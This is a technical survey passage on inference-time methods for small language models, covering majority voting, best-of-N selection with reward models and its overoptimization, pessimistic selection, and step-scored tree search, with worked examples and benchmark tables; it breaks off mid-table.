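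Philosophers have met the same difficulty with human juries, whose members see the same misleading evidence. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* restores independence by holding constant everything that influences all the votes, which it calls the group's decision problem, but this requires revising the assumption of competence too. Holding the question constant likewise makes a language model's samples independent, but the model is right less than half the time on some questions. On those questions, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

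### Accuracy that rises and then falls

With only two possible answers, more votes always help on a question the model gets right more than half the time and always hurt on one it gets right less than half the time. Adding two votes to an odd number changes the result only if the vote was decided by one and both new votes go to the losing side. If q is the chance that a single sample is correct, going from $2n+1$ to $2n+3$ votes changes the accuracy by

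$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{n+1}\,(2q-1).$$

The last factor is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when $q$ is below one half. The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest when $q$ is one half, so questions on which the model is nearly undecided take the most votes to settle.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* how these opposite movements can make a benchmark score rise and then fall. The table uses one pair of success rates from their simulations, 85 per cent on easy questions and 40 per cent on hard ones, and assumes that 60 per cent of questions are easy.

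| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 70% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 9 | 99% | 27% | 70% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 61% |

Majority voting makes most of its gain on the easy questions within five votes, but it keeps losing accuracy on the hard ones long afterwards because their success rates are closer to one half. As the number of votes grows, the score approaches 60 per cent, seven points below that of a single sample. If the hard questions' success rates are further from one half than the easy ones', accuracy can instead fall before it rises, as it did in Chen and colleagues' simulation with success rates of 65 per cent on easy questions and 10 per cent on hard ones.

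For a mixture like this one, they also derive the best number of votes. If a share α of questions is easy, with success rate $p_1$, and the rest have success rate $p_2$, accuracy peaks at about

$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\ln\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}},$$

which is 5.2 in the example. The theorem in which they classify the shapes is unreliable, however. Its proof treats $p(1-p)$ as larger for the easy questions in a case like this, when it is smaller (0.13 against 0.24), so the printed conditions contradict their own simulations.

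The pattern also appeared with a real model. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 500 claims from AVERITEC, a fact-checking benchmark with four possible verdicts, and took votes of 2 to 1,000 samples. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. On one easy claim, the model gave the correct verdict 67 per cent of the time. On a hard one, it gave the correct verdict 34 per cent of the time and the same wrong verdict 56 per cent of the time. Accuracy still declined when the vote excluded answers that the model itself judged wrong.

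A model's average accuracy is not enough to predict how majority voting will affect it. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) constructs five sets of two-answer questions with the same single-sample accuracy of 75 per cent. As votes are added, accuracy stays constant on one set, falls on another and rises slowly on a third. On the fourth it falls and then rises, and on the fifth it rises and then falls. In theory, accuracy can change direction infinitely many times as votes are added, but its rises and falls add up to at most 50 percentage points.

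Liu also proves a limit on forecasting the accuracy of majority votes. A developer who draws J labelled samples per question can work out the accuracy of votes with up to J samples. However many questions the developer tests, two sets of questions can match perfectly on all J samples and still differ in accuracy for larger votes.

### Small reasoning models with unlimited votes

Voting can fail, as these examples show, but it usually helps recent small reasoning models on mathematics problems. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) drew at least 80 answers per problem from 11 models to estimate the accuracy of a vote with infinitely many samples. The table shows single-sample accuracy, followed by this estimate.

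| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.5 → 80.0% | 65.5 → 73.3% | not reported |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 71.6 → 86.7% | 60.0 → 73.3% | 58.4 → 62.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 72.9 → 86.7% | 64.3 → 83.3% | 65.8 → 72.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0 → 86.7% | 74.4 → 80.0% | not reported |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.0 → 90.0% | 74.4 → 90.0% | 64.2 → 72.2% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5 → 86.7% | 62.7 → 76.7% | 66.1 → 69.2% |

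On AIME 2024, the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron gains 15 points and overtakes a single sample from Qwen3-14B. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, though, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Komiyama and colleagues also removed answers that their program could not read, which favours some of the weaker models.

The gains are smaller on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science benchmark, perhaps partly because of the form of the answers. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so wrong answers can scatter widely and a correct answer can win with well under half the votes. GPQA questions have four options, so all the wrong votes fall on just three answers, and one of those can be especially tempting.

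Voting suits a small model when answers are short, wrong answers vary, and the model reaches the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. It needs no training and no second model in memory. With five samples from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, it also did better than the reward models and language-model judges that Komiyama and colleagues tried. Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, as the Nemotron model's is on eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and more votes would not correct those errors.

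A system can approach the limit of majority voting with far fewer samples by stopping early when the answers agree. Komiyama and colleagues compute the odds that the leading answer is the model's most likely one, allowing for answers that have not appeared yet, and stop when the odds are high enough. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, an average of three samples matched a fixed vote of ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed vote of 100. Token use fell by less, because the problems on which the method stops early tend to have short solutions. Early agreement shows only that the system has found the model's most likely answer, so the search also stops as early as possible when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

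### Whether a second model corrects the first

Adding samples from a second model can help majority voting if the two models make different mistakes. In the earlier case, 30 per cent of one model's samples were correct and 35 per cent agreed on a wrong answer. Suppose a second model is also correct 30 per cent of the time, but 35 per cent of its samples agree on a different wrong answer, and each model rarely gives the other's wrong answer. Voting over either model's samples alone selects a wrong answer. In an equal mixture, the correct answer wins with 30 per cent of the votes, because each wrong answer gets only about 17.5 per cent. Mixing does not help if both models give the same wrong answer most often.

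A second model can therefore help by solving problems that the first cannot or by making different mistakes, but the evidence on both is discouraging.

Different models can fail on the same problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports, for example, that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH have a correlation of 0.80, and that both models fail in more than 95 per cent of attempts on 38 of the 128 problems. Mixing the two models gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if they failed independently. These gains seem to be in coverage, so the gain for a vote could be smaller or larger. The paper's estimates of the correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 across the pairs of models examined on MATH and CodeContests.

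In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and, for every pair of models, looked only at the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
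| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures. If a developer replaces both models in a mixture with better ones, the new models' remaining mistakes may therefore overlap more.

The comparison with random errors somewhat overstates what the models have in common, because multiple-choice questions often include a wrong option that looks right, and unrelated models could both choose it. The cause doesn't affect the vote, since the wrong option gets votes from both models either way.

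Mixing models can still help. Komiyama and colleagues looked for the weights that make a combined vote correct on the most problems. On AIME 2025, adding the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron to GPT-OSS-20B raised the limit from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent, a gain of one problem, even though Nemotron alone reaches only 73 per cent.

Choosing weights requires problems with known answers, and weights that work well on one set may not work well on another. Komiyama and colleagues chose weights for 165 combinations of three models on AIME 2024 and tested them on AIME 2025. The weighted mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of them, or 64 per cent. When memory is limited, a single larger model may also work better than two smaller ones that take up the same space.

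### Giving some votes more weight

A vote can also count some samples more than others, for instance according to the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, a rough measure of its confidence. After many samples, the total weight behind answer y is proportional to

$$p(y)\times \bar{w}(y),$$

where $\bar{w}(y)$ is the average weight of the samples that end in y. The vote now settles on the answer with the largest product.

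In the 30 to 35 case, the correct answer wins if its samples have, on average, more than 1.17 times the weight of the samples for the favoured wrong answer. Even a slight tendency to be more confident when correct would reverse the result. But if the model is equally confident in both answers, the wrong one still wins, and if it is more confident in its usual mistake, weighting makes the vote settle on that mistake with fewer samples. Confidence does not seem to be a good substitute for counting votes. When Komiyama and colleagues picked one of five answers by the model's self-certainty, accuracy was lower than with an ordinary vote.

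Filtering samples before a majority vote gives each one a weight of one or zero, and even a very weak filter can help. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's samples are correct and 35 per cent give the same wrong answer. A checker accepts every correct sample and 80 per cent of the samples with each wrong answer. Only 35 per cent of accepted samples are correct, so picking one at random is only slightly better than a single attempt. But the accepted samples include 30 correct ones for every 28 with the most common wrong answer, so the correct answer eventually wins the vote, though this may take several thousand samples. The filter doesn't help if the checker always accepts the most common wrong answer, as may happen when it makes the same error as the model.

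Solutions can also be filtered by length before voting. Agarwal and colleagues studied votes among only the shortest or only the longest solutions, and compared how often short and long solutions to the same problems were correct.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
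| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

Counting only short solutions looks safe for QwQ-32B, and it saves time because the system can stop once enough samples have finished. For Qwen3-32B, the same rule would discard the better solutions to hard problems. Agarwal and colleagues used an answer key to sort problems into easy and hard, but new problems don't come with an answer key. All three models are at the upper end of the sizes considered here, and smaller ones may behave differently.

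### Answers that cannot be counted

Majority voting requires a program to recognise when two samples give the same answer. This is simple for multiple-choice letters and whole numbers, but can be harder for fractions and formulas, which can be written in more than one way. Suppose 40 per cent of samples are correct, but half of these give the answer as 1/2 and the other half as 0.5. A program that treats these as different answers gives each 20 per cent of the vote, so a wrong answer with 25 per cent wins.

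Correct programs for the same problem rarely have identical text, so AlphaCode and CodeT compare how programs behave when run. Majority voting can still select a wrong program, because programs based on the same misunderstanding of the problem also produce the same outputs.

Majority voting can't replace a verifier for proofs. Every attempt to prove a given theorem ends in the same conclusion, so a vote on conclusions would be unanimous whether or not the arguments were valid. Counting proofs that use the same method would show only which method the model uses most often. If one attempt in 10,000 is valid, the Lean proof checker can identify it, but a majority vote would not select it.

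## Picking the top-scored answer with a reward model

If only one sample in fifty ends in the correct answer, a majority vote will almost never choose it. Best-of-N with an outcome reward model can, because it scores each solution separately and picks the one with the highest score.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) developed an early version of this method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and released GSM8K to test it. They trained a generator on GSM8K's training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem from it, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model to predict the label from the problem and the solution. Some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so the second model also learns to give some bad solutions high scores.

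When a 6-billion-parameter reward model picked from 100 solutions written by a generator of the same size, the pair slightly outperformed a single attempt by a trained 175-billion-parameter model. If the solutions are equally long, generating and scoring all 100 takes about seven times as much arithmetic as the large model's one attempt. But at 16 bits per parameter, the two small models together need 24 gigabytes of memory, while the large one needs 350. The reward model did not help when the training set was small.

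Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the reward model separately, and found that a large generator with a small reward model did much better than a small generator with a large reward model. Someone with limited memory should therefore probably give most of it to the generator. The researchers suspect that a reward model often relies on coarse features of a solution instead of checking it thoroughly.

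With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of candidate solutions per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly, which a larger search is more likely to find.

### Why the highest score overstates quality

A candidate can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the candidates' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation.

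| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | Best quality available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

On average, half of the top-scored answer's score is error, even though the error of a randomly chosen answer averages zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

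True quality still rises with every row of the table. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if quality and error are independent and normal, a candidate's expected quality is a fixed share of its score. That share is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error, which is one half here. Errors of this kind make search less productive but can't make it harmful. Accuracy can fall only if the errors are worse among the highest scores than just below them.

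### Success depends on the top of the score range

Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts at a problem, 900 get a low score, and 90 of these are correct. Another 99 get a high score, and 90 of them are correct. The remaining attempt is wrong but gets the highest score, perhaps because it uses phrases that the reward model strongly associates with good solutions. The table compares submitting the top-scored attempt with submitting the first attempt whose score is high or higher.

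| Candidates | Top-scored is correct | First above the threshold is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 9% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% |
| 45 | 86% | 89% |
| 100 | 82% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 90% |

Top-score selection submits the misleading solution whenever it is among the candidates. This rarely happens with 45 candidates, which usually include a good solution, but it happens 63 per cent of the time with 1,000.

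*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves the general rule that, as N grows, the success rate of top-score selection approaches the precision at the very top of the score range, while that of a fixed threshold approaches the average precision of everything above it. In this example, the two limits are 0 and 90 per cent. If the one extreme solution in 1,000 were correct, top-score selection would approach 100 per cent and be the better method. Dorner and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same limit if the threshold is tightened indefinitely.

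*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses data showing that a scorer can select answers well on one benchmark and badly on another. A 70-billion-parameter Llama generated the candidates, and Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, scored them. On MATH500, the top-scored answer was correct 86 to 93 per cent of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81 per cent when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for a single judge call. Because the judges and Weaver score answers differently, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of picking the highest score.

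Accuracy can also level off without falling, as it did when Brown and colleagues used a reward model to choose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MATH solutions. This happens when the top 0.1 per cent of candidates are no more reliable than the top 1 per cent. Further search then wastes computation, but in a real decline, as on GSM8K in 2021, it also loses answers that a shorter search would have got right. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for a real decline, in which a higher score comes with strictly lower true quality. A flat benchmark average may still include declines on some problems, offset by gains on others.

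Top-score selection has the practical advantage of needing no threshold. Iyengar compared the scores that 19 reward models gave to wrong MATH500 answers from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. The larger model's answers scored higher overall, which does not affect a choice among candidates from one generator but could distort a choice among candidates from both.

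### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge a very large number of answers. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then selected answers with these smaller models and recorded the gold model's score for each selected answer.

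To measure how hard a search selects, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the submitted answers have moved from the generator's ordinary output. Let u be the share of the generator's answers that score below the winner. For a single attempt, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N attempts, its probability density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so if answers never tie, the divergence is

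$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

It is 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in candidates soon adds only about 2.3.

If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward over a single attempt closely follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000, so the later part of the curve was a prediction.

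With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, where the divergence is 4 and the number of candidates is 147. The gain then declines slowly, and about two-thirds of the peak gain remains at 60,000 candidates. If a better reward model lowers β by a fifth and leaves α unchanged, the peak moves to d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, but the peak gain rises by only a quarter. A better reward model can therefore greatly increase the number of candidates that can be sampled before the gain declines, while increasing the peak gain much less.

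In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size, and larger reward models led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. More data helped after that, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the effect of dataset size.

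The generator's size had less effect on where the peak occurred. With the same 12-million-parameter reward model, generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. The smaller one gained more because its single attempts were worse. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is encouraging for small models.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the reward model may keep scoring them higher when the extra length no longer helps. The gold scores, though, are the stand-in model's preference ratings and don't measure whether an answer is correct. The formula must eventually fail for right-or-wrong answers, because it predicts that scores fall without limit and accuracy cannot fall below zero.

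### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the damage that a reward model's errors can do. Suppose a correct answer deserves a score of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the scores have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ over the generator's own answers. For a problem that the generator solves in a fraction p of attempts, their bound implies that once N is at least 1/p, the failure rate is at most about

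$$e^{-Np} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

up to constant factors. The exponential is roughly the chance that no candidate is correct, so it represents the loss from generation. The square-root term represents the loss from selection. It grows because drawing N candidates makes any particular answer up to N times as likely to be submitted, including an answer with a large scoring error.

An error that sounds small can therefore be far too large for a weak generator. In the opening case, where p = 0.02, a useless reward model that gives every answer a score of 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.02. With 200 candidates, the error would have to be 400 times smaller to bring the square-root term down to 0.1.

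Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows with the square root of N. These cases prove that best-of-N can get worse as N grows, but not that it will with every reward model. When answers vary in quality instead of being right or wrong, even the best choice of N can leave a loss proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, these losses are 0.046 and 0.01.

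Their remedy, which they call inference-time pessimism, limits how strongly a high score can influence the choice. It works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Choose a cut-off λ so that the average of $\max(0, (\text{score}-\lambda)/\beta)$ over the candidates is 1. This quantity is each candidate's weight. The setting β, unrelated to Gao's coefficient, controls the caution.
3. Go through a set of candidates in order and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could receive.
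4. Submit the first accepted candidate.

For scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, setting β to 0.2 gives a cut-off of 0.4. The top candidate gets a weight of 3 and is always accepted when considered. The next gets a weight of 1 and is accepted a third of the time. The other two are never accepted. A larger β lowers the cut-off and spreads the choice over more candidates.

With a well-chosen β, this method achieves the best possible loss up to a constant factor. With any fixed β, its performance never drops below a guaranteed minimum, however large N becomes. Accuracy can still fall if it starts above that minimum.

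Huang and colleagues tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a generator with 3.8 billion parameters, and four reward models small enough to run alongside it. The tasks included GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single attempt, with a budget of 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | GSM8K, top score | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, top score | MMLU, pessimistic | MATH, top score | MATH, pessimistic |
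|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

On GSM8K, choosing the answer that OASST scored highest was less accurate than making one attempt, which is the clearest case of harm. With several different generators, accuracy there rose and then fell as N grew, so the decline is real. Results at a single budget can't show whether the other combinations had peaked at a smaller one. The pessimistic method removed the harm from OASST but left almost no gain, because it cannot supply information that the scores lack. Replacing OASST with the 3-billion-parameter Llama-RM helped far more, and that model also beat the 7-billion-parameter Armo-RM on two of the three tasks.

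The comparison gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each task but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. A user who can tune β on labelled problems could also tune N. Many of the differences are also within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K but 4 to 6 on the other tasks. Huang and colleagues expected small gains, because their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

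### Finding where to stop

Khalaf and colleagues try to locate the peak directly. Their main theorem is that true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. If so, a search for the best N has at most one turning point to find.

The theorem is too general as stated because it allows true quality to depend on the score in any way. In the earlier example, where one solution in 1,000 is misleading, suppose that one attempt in a million is correct and scores higher than the misleading one. Success then rises to 86 per cent at 45 candidates, falls to about 1 per cent at 10,000 and climbs back to 63 per cent at a million, which makes two turning points. The theorem does hold if true quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases. The recovery in this example takes more candidates than any sensible budget allows, but a reward model with several kinds of error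 could produce more than one peak within a practical budget.

Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores, which might come from a more expensive judge. It converts the reward-model scores to percentiles and estimates the average true quality r(u) at each percentile u. It then finds the N for which

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

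The left side is the rate at which true quality changes with N. The factor $1+N\ln u$ is positive only for u above $e^{-1/N}$, which is the top 1 per cent of answers when N = 100. Increasing N shifts the choice towards those answers and away from the ones just below, and the search should stop when this shift no longer improves true quality.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. At λ = 0 every candidate has an equal chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. A third option, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of candidates with a chosen average and submits the top-scored one. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-Poisson comes very close to the best possible trade-off between scoring high and staying close to the generator's ordinary output.

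The measured gain from soft best-of-N comes from an artificial test on 60,000 answers to one prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. In this test, the score equalled the true reward except in the top 5 per cent, where the true reward fell as the score rose. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Tuning N in ordinary best-of-N would also have avoided much of this shortfall.

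In a second test, Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models of 44 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the generator's size, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A quarter of the labels were wrong in some runs. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. In some runs, performance peaked and then declined, and tuning N or λ kept it at the peak. When a reward model consistently gave higher scores to worse answers, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

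Cobbe and colleagues had already used a simpler safeguard, a majority vote among the top-scored solutions. Letting the top three to five vote worked best with 100 solutions, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200. The vote prevents a single wrong solution with a high score from deciding the outcome, but several that share the same wrong answer can still decide it.

All these remedies assume that a high score is some evidence of correctness, which may not be true of small models' scores outside the tasks they were trained for. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) had models score 250 pairs of correct and incorrect Lean proofs, counting a success only if the correct proof scored strictly higher. The best small judge, with 7 billion parameters, succeeded on 52.8 per cent of pairs, and another of the same size on 43.6 per cent. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which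 is good at writing such proofs, succeeded on 13.7 per cent. Because ties count as failures, these rates can't be compared directly with the 50 per cent expected from coin-flipping. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70.1 per cent, but it had also written or edited the incorrect proofs. The study did not test best-of-N, and a search can check finished proofs with Lean itself.

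## Tree search guided by step-level scores

Because a process reward model scores single steps, a search can drop a bad solution early and use the saved computation to continue better ones.

### Beam search on one problem

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose only digits are 0 and 2. Suppose a beam search writes four steps in each round, keeps the two with the highest scores and continues each in two ways. The steps and scores in the table are invented.

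| Round | Proposed step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: It ends in 0, and its digits add up to a multiple of 3. | 0.9 | yes |
| 1 | B: It is divisible by 10 and by 3. | 0.8 | yes |
| 1 | C: The multiples of 30 begin 30, 60, 90. | 0.5 | no |
| 1 | D: The smallest candidate is 20, so the answer is 20. | 0.1 | no |
| 2 | After A: Each 2 adds 2 to the sum, so it needs three 2s. | 0.9 | yes |
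| 2 | After A: The digits add up to 3. | 0.2 | no |
| 2 | After B: So it ends in 0, and its digits add up to a multiple of 3. | 0.7 | yes |
| 2 | After B: The smallest such number is 30. | 0.3 | no |

In the third round, a continuation of the first surviving path puts the three 2s before a single 0 and gets 2220, which is correct. The search had discarded step C, which was true and might also have led the model to the answer, so even a successful search can discard usable paths. With a budget of N and M continuations per path, the search keeps N/M paths in each round and generates about as much text as N independent solutions.

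Liu and colleagues ran beam search on this problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, guided by each of two 8-billion-parameter process reward models. With the first reward model, the search ended at 660, which contains the forbidden digit 6, and the step that introduced 660 got the highest score in the solution, 0.87. With the second, the search reached 2220. Each reward model scored the final line of its solution 0.81. The first model was trained on shorter solutions (237 tokens on average, compared with 333 for the second), and it led the search to a shorter solution.

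### Separate subtrees and Monte Carlo tree search

In beam search, all surviving paths can descend from the same first step. If that step is wrong, every finished solution inherits the error. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) divides the budget of N paths among N/M separate subtrees and runs a beam search in each, so a scoring mistake in one subtree can't remove the paths in another. With N = 16 and M = 4, ordinary beam search keeps the best four of all 16 paths, while DVTS keeps the best path in each of four subtrees.

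Monte Carlo tree search can also return to a branch it left earlier. It usually continues a partial solution to the end, scores the result and credits that score to the earlier steps. This gives it better information about each step but uses more computation. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a simplified version called lookahead search, which writes up to k further steps before scoring the current one. Lookahead search uses k + 1 times as much computation as beam search with the same number of paths, and it generally did worse than the other methods for the same total computation.

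Full Monte Carlo tree search has produced large gains over single attempts by small models. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024) describes rStar, which runs 32 rounds of this search per problem. On MATH500, two small models solved 17.8 and 32.2 per cent of problems when shown a few worked examples. Tree search with a majority vote raised these scores to 38.3 and 48.4 per cent. Replacing the vote with checks by a small model raised the first score further, to 42.9 per cent, but the second only to 48.6. Some of the gain over a single attempt probably comes from voting, which can help without tree search.

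### Where the step scores come from

Human step labels are expensive, and they cover only the kinds of solution the labelers have read. Snell and colleagues trained a scorer on PRM800K, a public set of human labels on GPT-4 solutions, and used it to score solutions from Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-N easily found wrong solutions with high scores. The team suspects this happened because PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's.

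They switched to labels from rollouts. A model continues from a step several times, and the step's label is how often it reaches the correct answer. The rollouts can come from the generator that the scorer will later guide.

Rollouts can make a correct step look bad and a wrong step look good. If the model can finish the problem from a correct step only a tenth of the time, all eight rollouts fail with a probability of 43 per cent. If each rollout from a wrong step has a 2 per cent chance of reaching the answer, by luck or by correcting the mistake, at least one of the eight succeeds 15 per cent of the time. A low label for a correct step can be appropriate, because a step that the generator cannot build on is of little use to the search. It is a fault if the rollouts come from a model whose abilities differ from the generator's.

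The trained scorers make similar mistakes. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the sine of an angle is 0.7, the opposite side is 7, and the task is to find the adjacent side. The solution uses the adjacent side where it needs the hypotenuse and gets 7/0.7 = 10. The correct answer is √51, about 7.1. The scorer gives the wrong formula 0.90 and the final calculation 0.99. In another example, its scores fall from 0.90 to 0.46 as the solution correctly simplifies √242.

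These weaknesses affect the choice of search method. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, step-by-step search improved markedly with more compute when guided by some scorers, but did worse than a majority vote with others. Best-of-N usually beat step-by-step search when the scorer was weaker. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to scorers being applied to solutions unlike those they were trained on.

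### Difficulty and the choice of method

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Both methods added up the scores of solutions with the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets but often did worse with large ones. Some of its high-scoring solutions ended in empty, repetitive steps, and others had only one or two steps.

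They then divided the problems into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them. On the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, because the model rarely wrote a whole correct solution by itself and the scores could guide it towards one. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N while using 16 solutions per problem instead of 64. But Snell and colleagues first drew 2,048 solutions to estimate each problem's difficulty, and they left these out of the compute count. A user therefore could not get the saving by following their procedure, and would need a way to estimate difficulty with less compute.

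Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models. For models below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. For models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, DVTS did well on easy and medium problems. For models with 72 billion parameters, best-of-N was better at every difficulty, since a strong model can usually get the intermediate steps right without step-level guidance.

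### What the 1-billion-parameter result counts

In the comparison for which Liu and colleagues are best known, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved 72.2 per cent of MATH500 with a budget of 512, while Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct solved 71.4 per cent in one attempt, a difference of four problems. On AIME 2024, the small model solved three of the 30 problems and the large one solved seven. With search, the 3-billion-parameter Llama did better than the large model on both benchmarks, solving 75.6 per cent of MATH500 and nine AIME problems.

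The small model's score also depended on other models. The scorers in the study had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and the table of headline results does not list which one was used with the 1-billion-parameter model. With another generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 72-billion-parameter scorer gave the best reported MATH500 score, 91.0 per cent, compared with 88.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter scorer. A 32-billion-parameter model also extracted the 1-billion-parameter model's final answers, because some were not in the required format.

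The scorer greatly affects the total computation. If all solutions are equally long and the scorer reads every token once, the totals compare with the large model's single attempt as follows.

| What the count includes | Arithmetic, relative to one attempt by the 405B model |
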